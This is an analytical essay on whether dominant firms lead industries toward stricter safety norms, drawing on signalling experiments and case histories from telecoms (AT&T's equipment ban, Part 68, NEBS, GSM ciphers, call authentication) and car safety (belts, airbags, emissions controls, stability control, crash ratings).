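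The others can trust the leader's hard work as a signal of v. If v can be anything from zero upwards, there is an equilibrium in which the leader works 2v/3, twice as hard as when everyone knows v, and the others work out v from the leader's effort. When v is 3, the leader works 2, the others work 1 each, and the leader's payoff is 4 − 2 = 2. A leader who pretended that v was 6 would have to work 4. The others would then work 2 each, but the leader's payoff would be 8 − 8 = 0, so the leader has no reason to exaggerate. The team earns 9 in total, against 7.5 if everyone had known v from the start, because the leader works harder to convince the others. The leader earns only 2, less than the 2.5 each worker would get if everyone knew v.

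Brandt's country uses the same logic when it proves its costs are low by making a large cut in pollution. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, object that Hermalin's model leaves out inspiration, which many people would consider the most important part of leadership.

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested whether leading by example works through information or goodwill. They paired 192 Nottingham students, with new partners each round. A player could keep 40 pence or invest it, in which case both players received 0, 30 or 60 pence, each equally likely. When the return was 30 pence, investing cost the investor 10 pence but left the pair 20 pence better off.

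In some sessions only the leader knew the return. A leader has no reason to invest when the return is 0, so a follower who sees the leader invest can conclude that it is 30 or 60. The average of those is 45, which is more than the 40 the follower would keep by not investing. When leaders invested, followers did too 81 percent of the time. When the return was 30, leaders invested 75 percent of the time if followers could see their choice and 15 percent if not, so they seem to have expected followers to copy them. Letting followers see the leader's choice raised total investment by about half.

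In other sessions both players knew the return, and the leader's example stopped working. When it was 30 pence, followers copied an investment only a third of the time, and total investment was no higher than when they could not see the leader's choice. Most leaders kept their money, and no follower invested after seeing that, so the share of followers who invested at that return fell from 27 percent when the leader's choice was hidden to 9 percent when it was visible.

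Potters and colleagues add that Hermalin's result holds only if contributions don't replace each other. If the leader's effort makes the followers' effort less valuable, as in Hoel's model of pollution, having the leader move first will often reduce total effort, even when the leader knows more than they do.

This is one reason why being at the frontier might matter to a safety norm. A developer with the most capable model may see a new danger before anyone else, and an expensive precaution could then convince rivals that the danger is real. The advantage would fade as rivals built comparable models and ran their own tests. The precaution must also be a sacrifice. A precaution that attracts recruits and customers, as Amodei says Anthropic's practices do, is weaker evidence of danger, because a company might adopt it without believing the danger exists.

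### From students to firms

The players in these experiments were mostly students, and the stakes were small. Gächter and Renner's players earned about €6 in half an hour, and Potters and colleagues' earned about £11.50 in less than an hour. There are exceptions, such as Jack and Recalde's (2015) study of local leaders in Bolivia. Still, unlike the students, a company that delays a product must answer to its shareholders, and the decision involves contracts and perhaps billions of dollars.

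The games also omit the risk a cautious company fears most, which is losing customers and its leading position to rivals that skip precautions. A player who keeps tokens gets richer but takes none from the leader, and the leader keeps its position however generous it has been.

Because the leader is selected at random, the followers' change in behavior comes from the example itself and not from the personality or talent of whoever volunteers. But the leader in most of these games is an anonymous player with no advantage beyond moving first, so the experiments cannot show whether a dominant firm's example works better than a small firm's. They do count against the strong claim that only market leaders can set norms, since these players still influenced the others.

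Finally, everyone in these experiments sees the leader's first move, and nobody joins the group later. In a growing industry, new firms enter after the leader has set its example, some of them because the leader's caution has left them room. Followers in Gächter and Renner's experiment paid more attention to each other than to the leader, so one careless newcomer might undo much of what a good leader had achieved.

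## Case histories from telecoms

Market leadership in telecoms depends on network share rather than on having the best technology. The leaders in the laboratory games could only set an example, but the dominant American telephone company could do far more because hardly anyone could make a call without its wires. Before 1956, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) had a monopoly on long-distance service, and its local companies served areas with more than 80 percent of the country's telephones. The whole group was called the Bell System.

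### Bell's ban on outside equipment

AT&T let customers use only equipment it supplied, most of it made by its subsidiary Western Electric. A customer who attached anything else could lose service. State regulators accepted this rule, and so did the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) after it took over interstate telephone regulation in 1934. AT&T's safety argument for the rule was plausible, because a telephone puts electrical signals onto wires that repair workers handle and that run beside other people's wires. A faulty one can therefore do harm well beyond its own building.

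The first serious challenge to the rule came from the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup-like device that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. The company had sold it since 1921, and customers had put more than 125,000 into use. After the telephone companies told shops and users that the rule forbade the device, its maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. Seven years later the FCC sided with the telephone companies, although it had found that the device did no physical damage to the network. It objected that a speaker who pressed the cup tightly to the face sounded fainter and somewhat distorted to the person at the other end.

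The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America* (1956). The judges observed that a caller could get the same effect as the device by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which nobody proposed to forbid. Either way, only the two people on the call would notice the difference. The court held that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". After that, devices were supposed to be judged by the harm they did rather than by who had made them.

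In 1957 the FCC told AT&T to allow any device that did not harm its workers, its equipment or its service to the public. AT&T rewrote its rule but still barred customers from connecting their own systems. The FCC let the new version take effect and for years cited it to people who asked, without questioning whether it was valid.

Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, challenged the new version. His Carterfone was a cradle that relayed speech between an ordinary telephone handset and a two-way radio, so that someone in the field could talk to someone on the telephone. His company sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. In the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the commissioners found that the device did not harm the network. They struck down the whole ban rather than making an exception for the Carterfone, because the ban covered harmless and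 harmful devices alike, and declared that it had been unlawful from the beginning.

AT&T had argued that a company responsible for a system must control every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The commissioners replied that telephone companies could set reasonable technical standards for outside equipment and revise them as the network improved. Manufacturers would then have to meet the revised standards or leave the market.

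### The protective couplers

AT&T chose to require a protective coupler rather than set standards for other makers' equipment. Under the rules it filed in October 1968, customers could connect such equipment only through this box, which AT&T supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. The FCC let the rules take effect without approving them. In 1969 it recorded objectors' complaints that the rules still barred customers from using their own dialling equipment, even if it would do no harm.

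Much of what is known about AT&T's reasons comes from a lawsuit by Litton, which had tried to sell office telephone systems in competition with AT&T. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), AT&T said that an internal review group had considered standards feasible but feared antitrust trouble if AT&T certified its competitors' products. The group also thought that good equipment could be as dangerous as bad equipment if it was poorly installed or maintained, and that a coupler would protect the network from both.

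Litton answered with AT&T's own documents. In early 1968 an internal task force had called the coupler requirement "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted to buy their own equipment. A 1971 internal report said telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm" from the outside equipment already on the network. A 1972 report to management recommended dropping the couplers. Instead, AT&T's chairman, John deButts, announced in 1973 that the company would oppose any certification programme.

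Two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard come close to a controlled comparison. One leased its switchboard from AT&T, which had bought it from the manufacturer, and needed no coupler. The other bought its switchboard directly from the manufacturer and needed a coupler. The switchboards posed the same risk to the network, so only the difference in supplier can explain the different treatment.

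The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith, and it awarded Litton about $92 million, which antitrust law tripled. The appeal judges upheld the award, though they had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. Some of Litton's managers had paid bribes to win contracts, and the trial judge refused the company legal fees because of its misconduct during the exchange of evidence.

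The government's antitrust case against AT&T, *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1981), supports Litton's account. Midway through the trial, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the evidence so far tended to show that AT&T had never found empirical support for the couplers. But AT&T had not yet presented its defence, and the government's witnesses had conceded that substandard equipment could harm the network.

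The couplers closely match the strategy of raising rivals' costs. They added nothing to the price of AT&T's own telephones, and Litton argued that a coupler alone cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T, which shut competitors out of the home market altogether. AT&T had another financial motive. Telephone companies said profits on office equipment helped keep home service cheap, so losing office customers would have meant raising prices for everyone else.

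### How dangerous was outside equipment?

Whatever AT&T's motives, uncontrolled connection to its network may have been a real danger. In 1969 the FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether it was. The panel included an AT&T assistant vice president and a Bell Laboratories vice president, along with people from computer makers and large telephone users. Its report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful.

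One chapter of that study, *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, describes how customers' equipment could endanger telephone workers and disrupt the network. Workers handled cable pairs with bare hands because the wires were too fine and densely packed for gloves. Faulty equipment in a customer's building could put 110 volts on one of those wires, which is enough to kill but usually too low to trigger the lines' protective devices. Equipment with too strong a signal could cause noise or fragments of other people's conversations on long-distance lines. A tone near 2,600 hertz could imitate the network's own control signals, which might cut off a call or cause a billing error.

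The panel also noticed that people sending data, unlike people talking on the telephone, gain by sending a stronger signal than the network expects. They get fewer errors, while the extra noise falls on everyone else. This is the same problem as in the public-goods game, and it would have existed even if every manufacturer had been competent and honest.

The panel found that the network could be protected by couplers, by a programme of technical standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance, or by both. AT&T later told the Litton court that the panel had, on balance, considered the couplers appropriate. In its letter to the FCC, however, the Academy left the choice between the two methods to economic and social considerations outside the study.

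There was much less evidence of actual harm. State utility regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment and announced in April 1973 that the equipment had clearly made telephone service worse. According to the History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*, the FCC reviewed the data five weeks later and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The state regulators had counted problems without comparing the two groups.

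The FCC's comparison also has a weakness. By then the rules required couplers on most customer equipment, so finding no difference might mean that the couplers worked. Equipment connected without couplers provides better evidence. Some users had long connected outside equipment directly, and the FCC concluded in 1975 that nobody had shown that this harmed the network. AT&T's 1972 internal report made a similar point about the growing number of devices that customers had attached illegally.

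At least one outside product was dangerous. In 1974 Phonemate, which made a telephone answering machine that ran on four batteries, objected to the coupler requirement. The FCC assumed that four batteries could not hurt anything, but the machine had a design fault that could have caused harm in some circumstances. AT&T and Phonemate settled by having Phonemate build protective circuitry supplied by AT&T into each machine. The case supports the engineers who thought that outside equipment needed checking, but it also shows that a manufacturer could install the protection itself, without a separate box from AT&T.

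### Registration, and what followed

In late 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, which became Part 68 of its rules. A manufacturer could register a model by showing that it met certain technical limits, and telephone companies then had to let customers connect it directly. Manufacturers that did not want to register could keep using couplers. The telephone companies also had to register their own equipment, although the FCC exempted almost all of what they already had.

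The technical limits exist to prevent four harms: electric shocks to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, malfunctions in their billing equipment, and worse service for anyone other than the two parties to a call. The last follows the reasoning in Hush-A-Phone, since callers may still make their own conversation as hard to hear as they like.

Telephone companies and state regulators went to court to stop the programme. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the Fourth Circuit upheld it, and the majority described the challengers as trying to preserve the carriers' "private lawmaking authority" over independent manufacturers. One judge dissented, mainly because the FCC had not studied whether home subscribers would pay more. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In April 1978 the FCC dropped its last requirement for special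 protective circuitry in registered office systems. About 1.16 million couplers were still in use that July.

Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after count of electrocutions, damaged exchanges or ruined calls, so the evidence on what happened next is indirect. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) describes a competitive market with many suppliers, very low prices and new products such as modems. Telephone companies, manufacturers and testing laboratories had told the FCC the year before that networks still needed protection and that few, if any, of the technical requirements were unnecessary. The FCC then had industry bodies write the technical limits, replacing about 130 pages of federal rules. In its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001), the FCC said it expected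 no measurable increase in the possibility of harm from this change.

If outside equipment had been doing serious damage for two decades, the telephone companies would have had good reason to say so at that point. However, the FCC kept its ban on the four harms, and the definition is still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The record since 1978 is evidence that tested equipment is safe enough to connect, but not that untested equipment would have been.

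AT&T originated both the ban on connecting outside equipment to the telephone network and many of the technical limits that replaced it. Manufacturers had to obey the ban at once because AT&T controlled access to its network, and other telephone companies such as General Telephone enforced it too. The FCC later wrote the limits into its first Part 68 rules, over AT&T's opposition. It based those rules largely on the telephone companies' internal standards, because few outsiders knew how equipment and network affected each other. Replacing the ban took 22 years, from the Hush-A-Phone judgment to the end of the coupler requirements for registered equipment.

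Any company running a shared network would probably have needed something like the technical limits, but not the ban. The ban was nominally stricter but had no demonstrated safety benefit over the limits. Part 68 was stricter for AT&T's own new equipment, because the ban had never applied to it.

### NEBS

Bell also wrote requirements for the equipment in its telephone exchanges. The Network Equipment-Building System (NEBS), which Bell Laboratories developed in the 1970s, covers the equipment's space, heat, fire resistance, earthquake resistance and electrical safety. Manufacturers met these requirements because the Bell companies would not buy equipment that didn't.

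A court settlement broke up the Bell System in 1984, but the NEBS requirements stayed in use. The regional companies that inherited the local networks jointly owned a research company, Bellcore, which took over and published the requirements. Its successors have kept them up to date. No general federal law makes manufacturers comply, but large carriers write the requirements into their purchasing contracts, so they are effectively mandatory for suppliers who want those contracts.

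In this case the leader, Bell, originated the practice and acted as a gatekeeper, using its power as a buyer to spread it. Without Bell, owners of telephone exchanges would probably still have protected them, because they had their own reasons to prevent fires. In 1975, a fire in a single New York Telephone building cut off well over 100,000 telephones. But each owner would probably have written its own requirements, and suppliers would have had to meet several different sets. The common version was probably stricter than what small carriers would have demanded by themselves.

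NEBS differed from the couplers mainly in who paid. Bell's companies paid for excessive NEBS requirements through higher equipment prices, and requirements that were too lax put their own exchanges at risk. With the couplers, AT&T could require as much protection as it liked while its competitors' customers paid for it. A leader's purchasing standards are therefore more credible as safety measures than the conditions it sets for rivals, although expensive testing can still keep small suppliers out of the market.

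### Mobile phone ciphers

In the 1980s, European telephone administrations, many of them state monopolies, began work on GSM, a common digital mobile standard. Its designers encrypted calls between the handset and the base station with a secret algorithm, A5/1. They also made a deliberately weaker version, A5/2, for export to countries that Western governments did not want to have A5/1. Researchers showed in 1999 that they could break A5/2 almost immediately, and the industry later withdrew it from new handsets.

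GPRS, which added mobile data to GSM in the late 1990s, had its own secret cipher, GEA-1. Its 64-bit key should have forced an attacker to try up to 2^64 possibilities. Christof Beierle and colleagues obtained the algorithm and reported in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) that two of its three internal components, taken together, could start in only 2^40 different states, which made the search about 17 million times smaller. When they generated similar designs at random, they never got a weakness close to this one, so they concluded that it was deliberate. ETSI, the European standards body responsible, responded that export controls had limited the strength of the cipher.

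Governments therefore limited how strong the cipher could be, and a committee of experts designed one within that limit. Firms then built it into their products and kept it there. The standard had ruled out GEA-1 in new phones by 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found it in several phones released years later. Operators also chose which ciphers their networks used, and some kept using weak ones after better ones were available.

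GSM set a stricter security norm than the analogue phones before it, whose calls anyone with a suitable radio receiver could hear, but a weaker one than its engineers could have built. The weakness spread to every country that adopted the standard, and because the algorithms were secret, neither customers nor most operators could check how strong they were. Market leadership explains very little of this. A large phone maker could not have added stronger encryption alone, because the network had to support the same cipher.

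### American carriers since 2019

People who make illegal automated calls often fake the number that appears on the recipient's screen. STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards that lets the originating carrier digitally sign a call, so that the receiving carrier can check whether the caller has a right to the number. The signature is of little use unless every carrier along the route supports it, so carriers face the waiting problem that Farrell and Saloner modelled.

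The FCC's chairman pressed carriers in late 2018 to adopt the system voluntarily within about a year. Some of the largest, including AT&T, Comcast and T-Mobile, began signing calls in 2019, but others had made little progress. At the end of that year, Congress passed a law requiring the system, and the FCC set a deadline of June 2021 for large carriers. The market leaders had moved first, but the rest of the industry did not follow quickly enough for Congress or the FCC to rely on the leaders' example.

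Small carriers had two more years than large ones to start signing calls. The FCC later cut a year from the extension for small carriers that had no network facilities of their own, because they appeared to be the source of a disproportionate share of illegal calls. A carrier that makes money from such calls has no reason to copy a responsible competitor. Carriers also have to file their plans for stopping illegal calls in a public database, which helps the FCC check whether they comply. Calls still lose their signatures when they pass through older parts of the network that do not use internet technology.

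In 2024 American officials disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of several large carriers, including AT&T and Verizon. The intruders collected records of calls and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed requiring them to certify every year that they had a cybersecurity plan.

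The carriers' trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider. In November 2025, after a change of administration, the commissioners voted two to one to withdraw the ruling and the proposal. The majority called the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and pointed to measures that carriers had voluntarily agreed to take, such as faster patching and tighter access controls. The dissenting commissioner objected that nobody could enforce such promises.

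Carriers first adopted caller authentication voluntarily, and a legal requirement followed when adoption fell short. With network security, the legal ruling came first and was later withdrawn, leaving carriers' voluntary promises. Salt Typhoon had broken into the leading firms, so their existing practice was a poor model for others. Network security is also harder for outsiders to check than caller authentication, because a carrier can tell whether a call arrives with a signature but not whether a competitor has patched its routers. So it will be hard to know whether the promises bring carriers' security up to the level the withdrawn ruling would have required.

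### What archives can and cannot prove

Archives are most useful for establishing who did what, when, and what they said to each other at the time. A single case from an archive can also refute a general claim. A regulator imposed Part 68, a safety norm, over the market leader's objections, and the leader then had to follow it, so dominant firms do not always set the norms.

Some motives can look worse than others because of which documents are available. AT&T's doubts about its couplers are public because lawsuits forced it to hand over internal memos. No similar suits exposed the internal arguments about NEBS, and NEBS may look like disinterested engineering partly because nobody has gone through the files. A 1998 ETSI report stated that the GEA-1 cipher had to be exportable under the restrictions of the time, but the cipher itself stayed secret, so outsiders could not see how much that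 requirement had weakened it until Beierle and colleagues analysed it.

Case histories also pick up errors in the retelling. In *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, Tran (2019) went back to the record to correct misunderstandings about what the company had done in its dispute with AT&T. Customers waited more than twenty years after the 1956 judgment for the telephone network to open to competition, though the judgment is easily remembered as the moment it opened.

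Archives cannot show what would have happened if AT&T had adopted certification in 1968, or if GSM had been free of export controls. Comparisons within a history can sometimes help, but the one between the two Atlanta hotels shows how AT&T treated two customers, not how many accidents a rule prevented. Four histories also cannot show how often market leaders make safety norms stricter, especially since all four left a trail of lawsuits, government rulings or published specifications.

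## Case histories from car safety

No carmaker has ever had as much control over its customers as AT&T had. A driver who dislikes Ford's seat belts can buy a Chevrolet. Safety practices therefore have to spread between carmakers by imitation or through the law, which makes cars a better test of the race to the top than telephones. The market leaders in this section are the firms with the largest sales, except for Tesla, whose lead was in technology. In the United States, the sales leaders were long Ford and General Motors (GM), which sold nearly half of all new cars from the 1950s to the 1970s.

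### Ford's Lifeguard package

In 1955 Ford and Cornell University both crashed cars to see what injured the people inside. The results impressed Robert McNamara, who ran Ford's main car division. According to Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline*, Ford put a deep-centred steering wheel and stronger door latches on all its 1956 models. Buyers could also pay for a padded dashboard, a safer mirror and seat belts. The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* lists the belts at $9. Ford named the package Lifeguard and built its advertising around it.

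Chevrolet, GM's largest brand, also offered belts and a padded dashboard that year, but Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* notes that it hardly promoted them and few buyers chose them. People have since summed up the outcome with a remark by Henry Ford II, the head of Ford: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars."

The sales figures do not support the story that Ford's 1956 safety campaign drove customers away. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, but it had also done so in 1955, a record year for the industry. Ford's output for the 1956 model year fell by about 3 percent, from 1.45 million cars to 1.41 million, while Chevrolet's fell by about 8 percent, from 1.70 million to 1.57 million. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, concludes that buyers mostly ignored the campaign and that Ford kept the safety package for more than one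 year, contrary to many accounts.

Ford's 1956 safety options sold better than is often claimed. About a fifth of that year's Fords had seat belts, a respectable share for a device most drivers had never used. Curbside Classic says the share was not higher because a supplier could not keep up with orders.

Ford's rivals still did not follow its example. Chevrolet responded with a 1957 film that presented its existing brakes, steering and visibility as safety features, which Mac's Motor City Garage contrasts with Ford's new equipment. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", in the words of The Henry Ford, a museum. In Brandt's model, followers learn from what happens to the firm that goes first. Ford's rivals seem to have learned the wrong lesson, because its sales showed only that safety advertising made little difference either way. But rivals lost nothing by ignoring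 Ford, so they had no commercial reason to follow even if they read the figures correctly.

Nash, a smaller company, offered seat belts several years before Ford did. Lap belts became standard in the front seats of American cars in 1964, after a number of states had required them. Federal rules that took effect in 1968 covered belts, padding and steering columns.

### General Motors' airbags

Airbags had a better chance of starting a norm than Ford's belts because GM, the largest carmaker in the world, backed them. GM put them in a test fleet of Chevrolets in 1973 and sold them as an option on large Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs from 1974 to 1976. An airbag protects people who are not wearing a seat belt, and in the 1970s most Americans did not wear one.

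Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, counted only about 11,000 cars with air bags on the road, which together had covered more than 400 million miles. At the American death rate of the time, about 3.3 per 100 million miles, one would expect only about 13 deaths in that distance, too few to measure how many lives the bags saved. A rival that wanted proof of the bags' benefit before copying GM therefore did not have it.

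GM was also acting partly under regulatory pressure. In August 1974 a GM vice president told a Senate committee that it planned to offer airbags on most of its cars from early 1975, for around $200. The newspaper report of the hearing, reproduced in MotorBiscuit's *Vintage Car Safety News GM to Offer Airbags 1974 Cars*, adds that a federal standard would have required airbags or something similar in all 1976 models. The government then postponed the standard, and GM stopped selling airbags after the 1976 models. No other carmaker had followed GM by then.

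The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, later wanted to know why the sales effort had failed. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System*, which drew on GM's documents and interviews with dealers and customers, found that sellers first had to ease the fears and doubts that let people dismiss airbags as poor value.

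Some of the fears about airbags had a basis. *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) reviewed the serious injuries in GM's airbag cars and found that many had happened in minor or moderate frontal crashes. Tests with dummies and animals indicated that a person close to the bag when it inflated could suffer such injuries. Airbags killed more than 290 people in the United States between 1990 and 2008, many of them children, but they also saved thousands of lives. Rivals that waited in 1975 may have been trying to save money, but some caution was reasonable.

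An insurer's lawsuit helped make airbags the norm. The government cancelled the standard in 1981. State Farm, a large car insurer, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the cancellation. A new version followed in 1984. Carmakers could at first meet it with automatic belts, but Chrysler made driver's airbags standard on its American-built cars by 1990. In 1991 Congress ordered airbags for both front seats, and the requirement covered all new cars from the 1998 model year. That was more than twenty years after GM's first airbag cars, and State Farm's suit probably did more to make airbags the norm than GM's example did.

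### The pollution-control agreement

Ford and GM tried to move ahead of their rivals on safety, but the government accused the leading carmakers of agreeing not to do so on exhaust fumes.

A cleaner car costs its buyer money but benefits everyone in the city, so a carmaker can hardly charge extra for it. In 1955 the American carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let them use each other's pollution-control patents for free. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969) describes the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents from outsiders. According to Pop History Dig, the alleged conspiracy ran from 1953 to 1969.

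The government alleged that the companies had agreed to three delays. The first two concerned a valve that sends fumes leaking past the pistons back into the engine. In 1961 the companies allegedly agreed not to fit it outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have done so a year earlier, and they then allegedly agreed to delay an improved version. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models, although they could do so for the 1966 models.

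In the two-firm example, a company suffers only if it falls visibly behind, which can't happen when companies fit a device on the same day. The patent agreement had a similar effect. Sharing patents helps an existing device spread, but a company has less reason to invent anything if it must give its inventions to competitors.

The best evidence for the third allegation is what happened in California. State law required exhaust devices on new cars once the state had approved at least two. In June 1964 the state approved four, all from outside suppliers, and the requirement was to start with the 1966 models. Within about two months the carmakers announced that they would have their own systems ready by then. Time's *Autos* reported the government's claim that the carmakers had acted only because outsiders had developed similar devices. The carmakers then rejected exhaust systems from two of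 the outside firms, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, and used their own.

This sequence may reflect deliberate delay. A more innocent explanation is that the engineers could have met the earlier date, but at a cost nobody would approve without a legal threat. Either way, small suppliers and a state regulator changed the norm, and the market leaders followed.

The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage joint work on pollution. They settled in late 1969 through a consent decree, without admitting anything or paying a fine. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree forbade them to share confidential emissions technology or present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. The parties agreed to modify the decree in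 1982.

Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether the delays had happened. Fifteen states asked the Supreme Court in 1970 to hear their own case, but it declined. In a group of private suits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay or any plot against outside manufacturers. Lawyers make such concessions to narrow a case, so this does not show that there was no delay. The concern behind the decree, that competitors who discuss safety may agree to do less about it, has come up again in antitrust disputes over AI companies' safety talks.

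### Volvo's three-point belt

Volvo sold few cars outside Sweden when it introduced its seat belt, yet nearly every car now has a three-point belt like it. The lap belts of the 1950s held the hips but let the upper body fly forward. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer who had designed aircraft ejection seats, joined a chest strap and a lap strap at a low point beside the hip, and a driver could fasten the belt with one hand. Two Americans had patented a three-point belt in 1955, so Bohlin's contribution was making the belt easy to use.

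Volvo let other carmakers use its seat belt patent without a licence fee. Unlike the American companies in 1955, it shared a finished invention and did not ask its competitors for theirs in return. Because the belt was effective and free to copy, the delay before it came into general use is a fair measure of how much example alone can achieve.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Volvo fits the belt to front seats in the Nordic countries |
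| 1963 | Volvo fits it to cars for the United States |
| 1967 | Britain requires belts in the front seats of new cars |
| 1968 | The United States requires lap and shoulder belts in the outer front seats |
| 1970 | The Australian state of Victoria becomes the first place to make people wear belts |
| 1973 | The United States requires one-piece three-point belts in front, starting with 1974 models |
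| 1983 | Britain makes front-seat occupants wear belts, and use rises from about 40 to over 90 percent |
| 1984 | New York passes the first American state law on wearing belts, when about 14 percent of Americans use them |
| 2024 | About 91 percent of Americans in front seats wear belts |

Some carmakers offered three-point belts before any law required them, but the belts became standard only with the laws of the late 1960s. Widespread use took longer. Sixteen years after American cars began to be fitted with shoulder belts, only about one person in seven wore a belt.

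Volvo influenced the laws mainly by collecting evidence. In 1967 Bohlin published an analysis of 28,000 crashes in Sweden involving Volvos. People without belts died in crashes at all speeds, while nobody wearing the belt died in a crash below 60 miles per hour. Volvo could make this comparison despite its small market share because all its cars had the belt and some owners did not wear it. GM was many times Volvo's size, but its 11,000 airbag cars provided no comparable evidence.

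### Stability control and the moose test

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is actually turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes one wheel to bring it back on course. Mercedes-Benz developed it with Bosch, a German parts supplier, and began selling it in 1995 on its most expensive cars. BMW and Toyota introduced similar systems at about the same time, so the technology would very probably have arrived without Mercedes.

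In October 1997 a journalist from *Teknikens Värld*, a small Swedish car magazine, tested the new Mercedes A-Class, a small family car and the company's cheapest model, in a sudden swerve like the one a driver makes to avoid a moose. The car rolled over. Mercedes at first played the result down, then stopped deliveries for about three months, changed the suspension and made stability control, until then a luxury feature, standard on the A-Class. By the end of the decade it was standard on all Mercedes cars.

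Bosch mattered as much as Mercedes to the spread of stability control. Other carmakers could order the system from Bosch, which gained from every additional customer. Buying from a supplier is easier than copying the leader, because the follower does not have to work out what the leader did.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, then compared crash rates for models before and after they gained electronic stability control. In 2004 it found about 41 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes and 56 percent fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes. A follow-up in 2006 found a 43 percent reduction in all fatal crashes. These effects are unusually large for a safety device, and NHTSA's studies also found large effects.

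In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required stability control on all new light vehicles by the 2012 model year. About 29 percent of 2006 models had it. Based on carmakers' production plans, NHTSA expected 71 percent of 2011 models to have it without a rule, and estimated that adding it to the remaining 29 percent would save roughly 1,500 to 2,500 lives a year.

Sweden had no such rule at the time. Its road authority, insurers and large fleet buyers urged people to choose cars with stability control, and the share of new cars that had it rose from 15 percent to over 90 percent in about four years. A voluntary norm can therefore become almost universal, but Swedish buyers were getting the same advice from several sources they were likely to trust. In the United States, the share was heading for roughly 70 percent without a rule.

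### How crash-test ratings put pressure on every carmaker

Buyers cannot tell by looking at two cars which one will protect them better, so NHTSA began publishing crash-test results in 1979 under its New Car Assessment Program. It crashed cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour, while the law required protection at 30. A crash at 35 releases 36 percent more energy, so a car could meet the legal standard and still do badly in the published tests. IIHS began rating cars with a different frontal crash test in 1995, and Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997.

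Safety ratings penalize carmakers that lag, as the two-firm example requires. Testers buy the cars and publish the results for competing models side by side, so a carmaker cannot escape comparison by staying quiet. The Rover 100, a small British car, earned one star out of four in Euro NCAP's first round, and Rover ended production within the year. Ratings may also affect buyers who never read a test report, because journalists repeat the scores and carmakers advertise good ones.

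Testers also keep raising the standard. IIHS tightens the criteria for its Top Safety Pick awards over time, so a winning design can lose its award without changing. *Automakers, Safety Officials Make Crash Avoidance Systems Standard by 2022* describes how IIHS used its top award to promote automatic braking while the technology was still optional on many cars. The insurers who fund IIHS gain when all cars get safer because they pay fewer claims, whereas a leading carmaker gains most from safety when its rivals don't have it.

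Safety ratings often reveal weaknesses in cars from prestigious brands. In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which only a narrow strip of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. It first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury cars, and only three did well. A Volvo was one of the three, while Mercedes, Audi and Lexus models were among those rated poor.

Carmakers then improved their designs, but several strengthened only the side that was tested, which is the main weakness of ratings. In 2016, IIHS took seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver-side scores and ran the same test on the passenger side, which it did not yet rate. Only one protected the passenger as well as the driver. IIHS then added a passenger-side rating, and the gap closed.

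Ratings also tend to leave some vehicles without the technology they promote. NHTSA reported in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that only about 70 percent of vehicles had stability control while its ratings were promoting it, and that rear-view technology had reached about the same level. NHTSA doubted that ratings would work as well for systems that protect pedestrians, because the car's buyer is not the person who benefits. Detroit's exhaust controls had the same problem to a greater degree.

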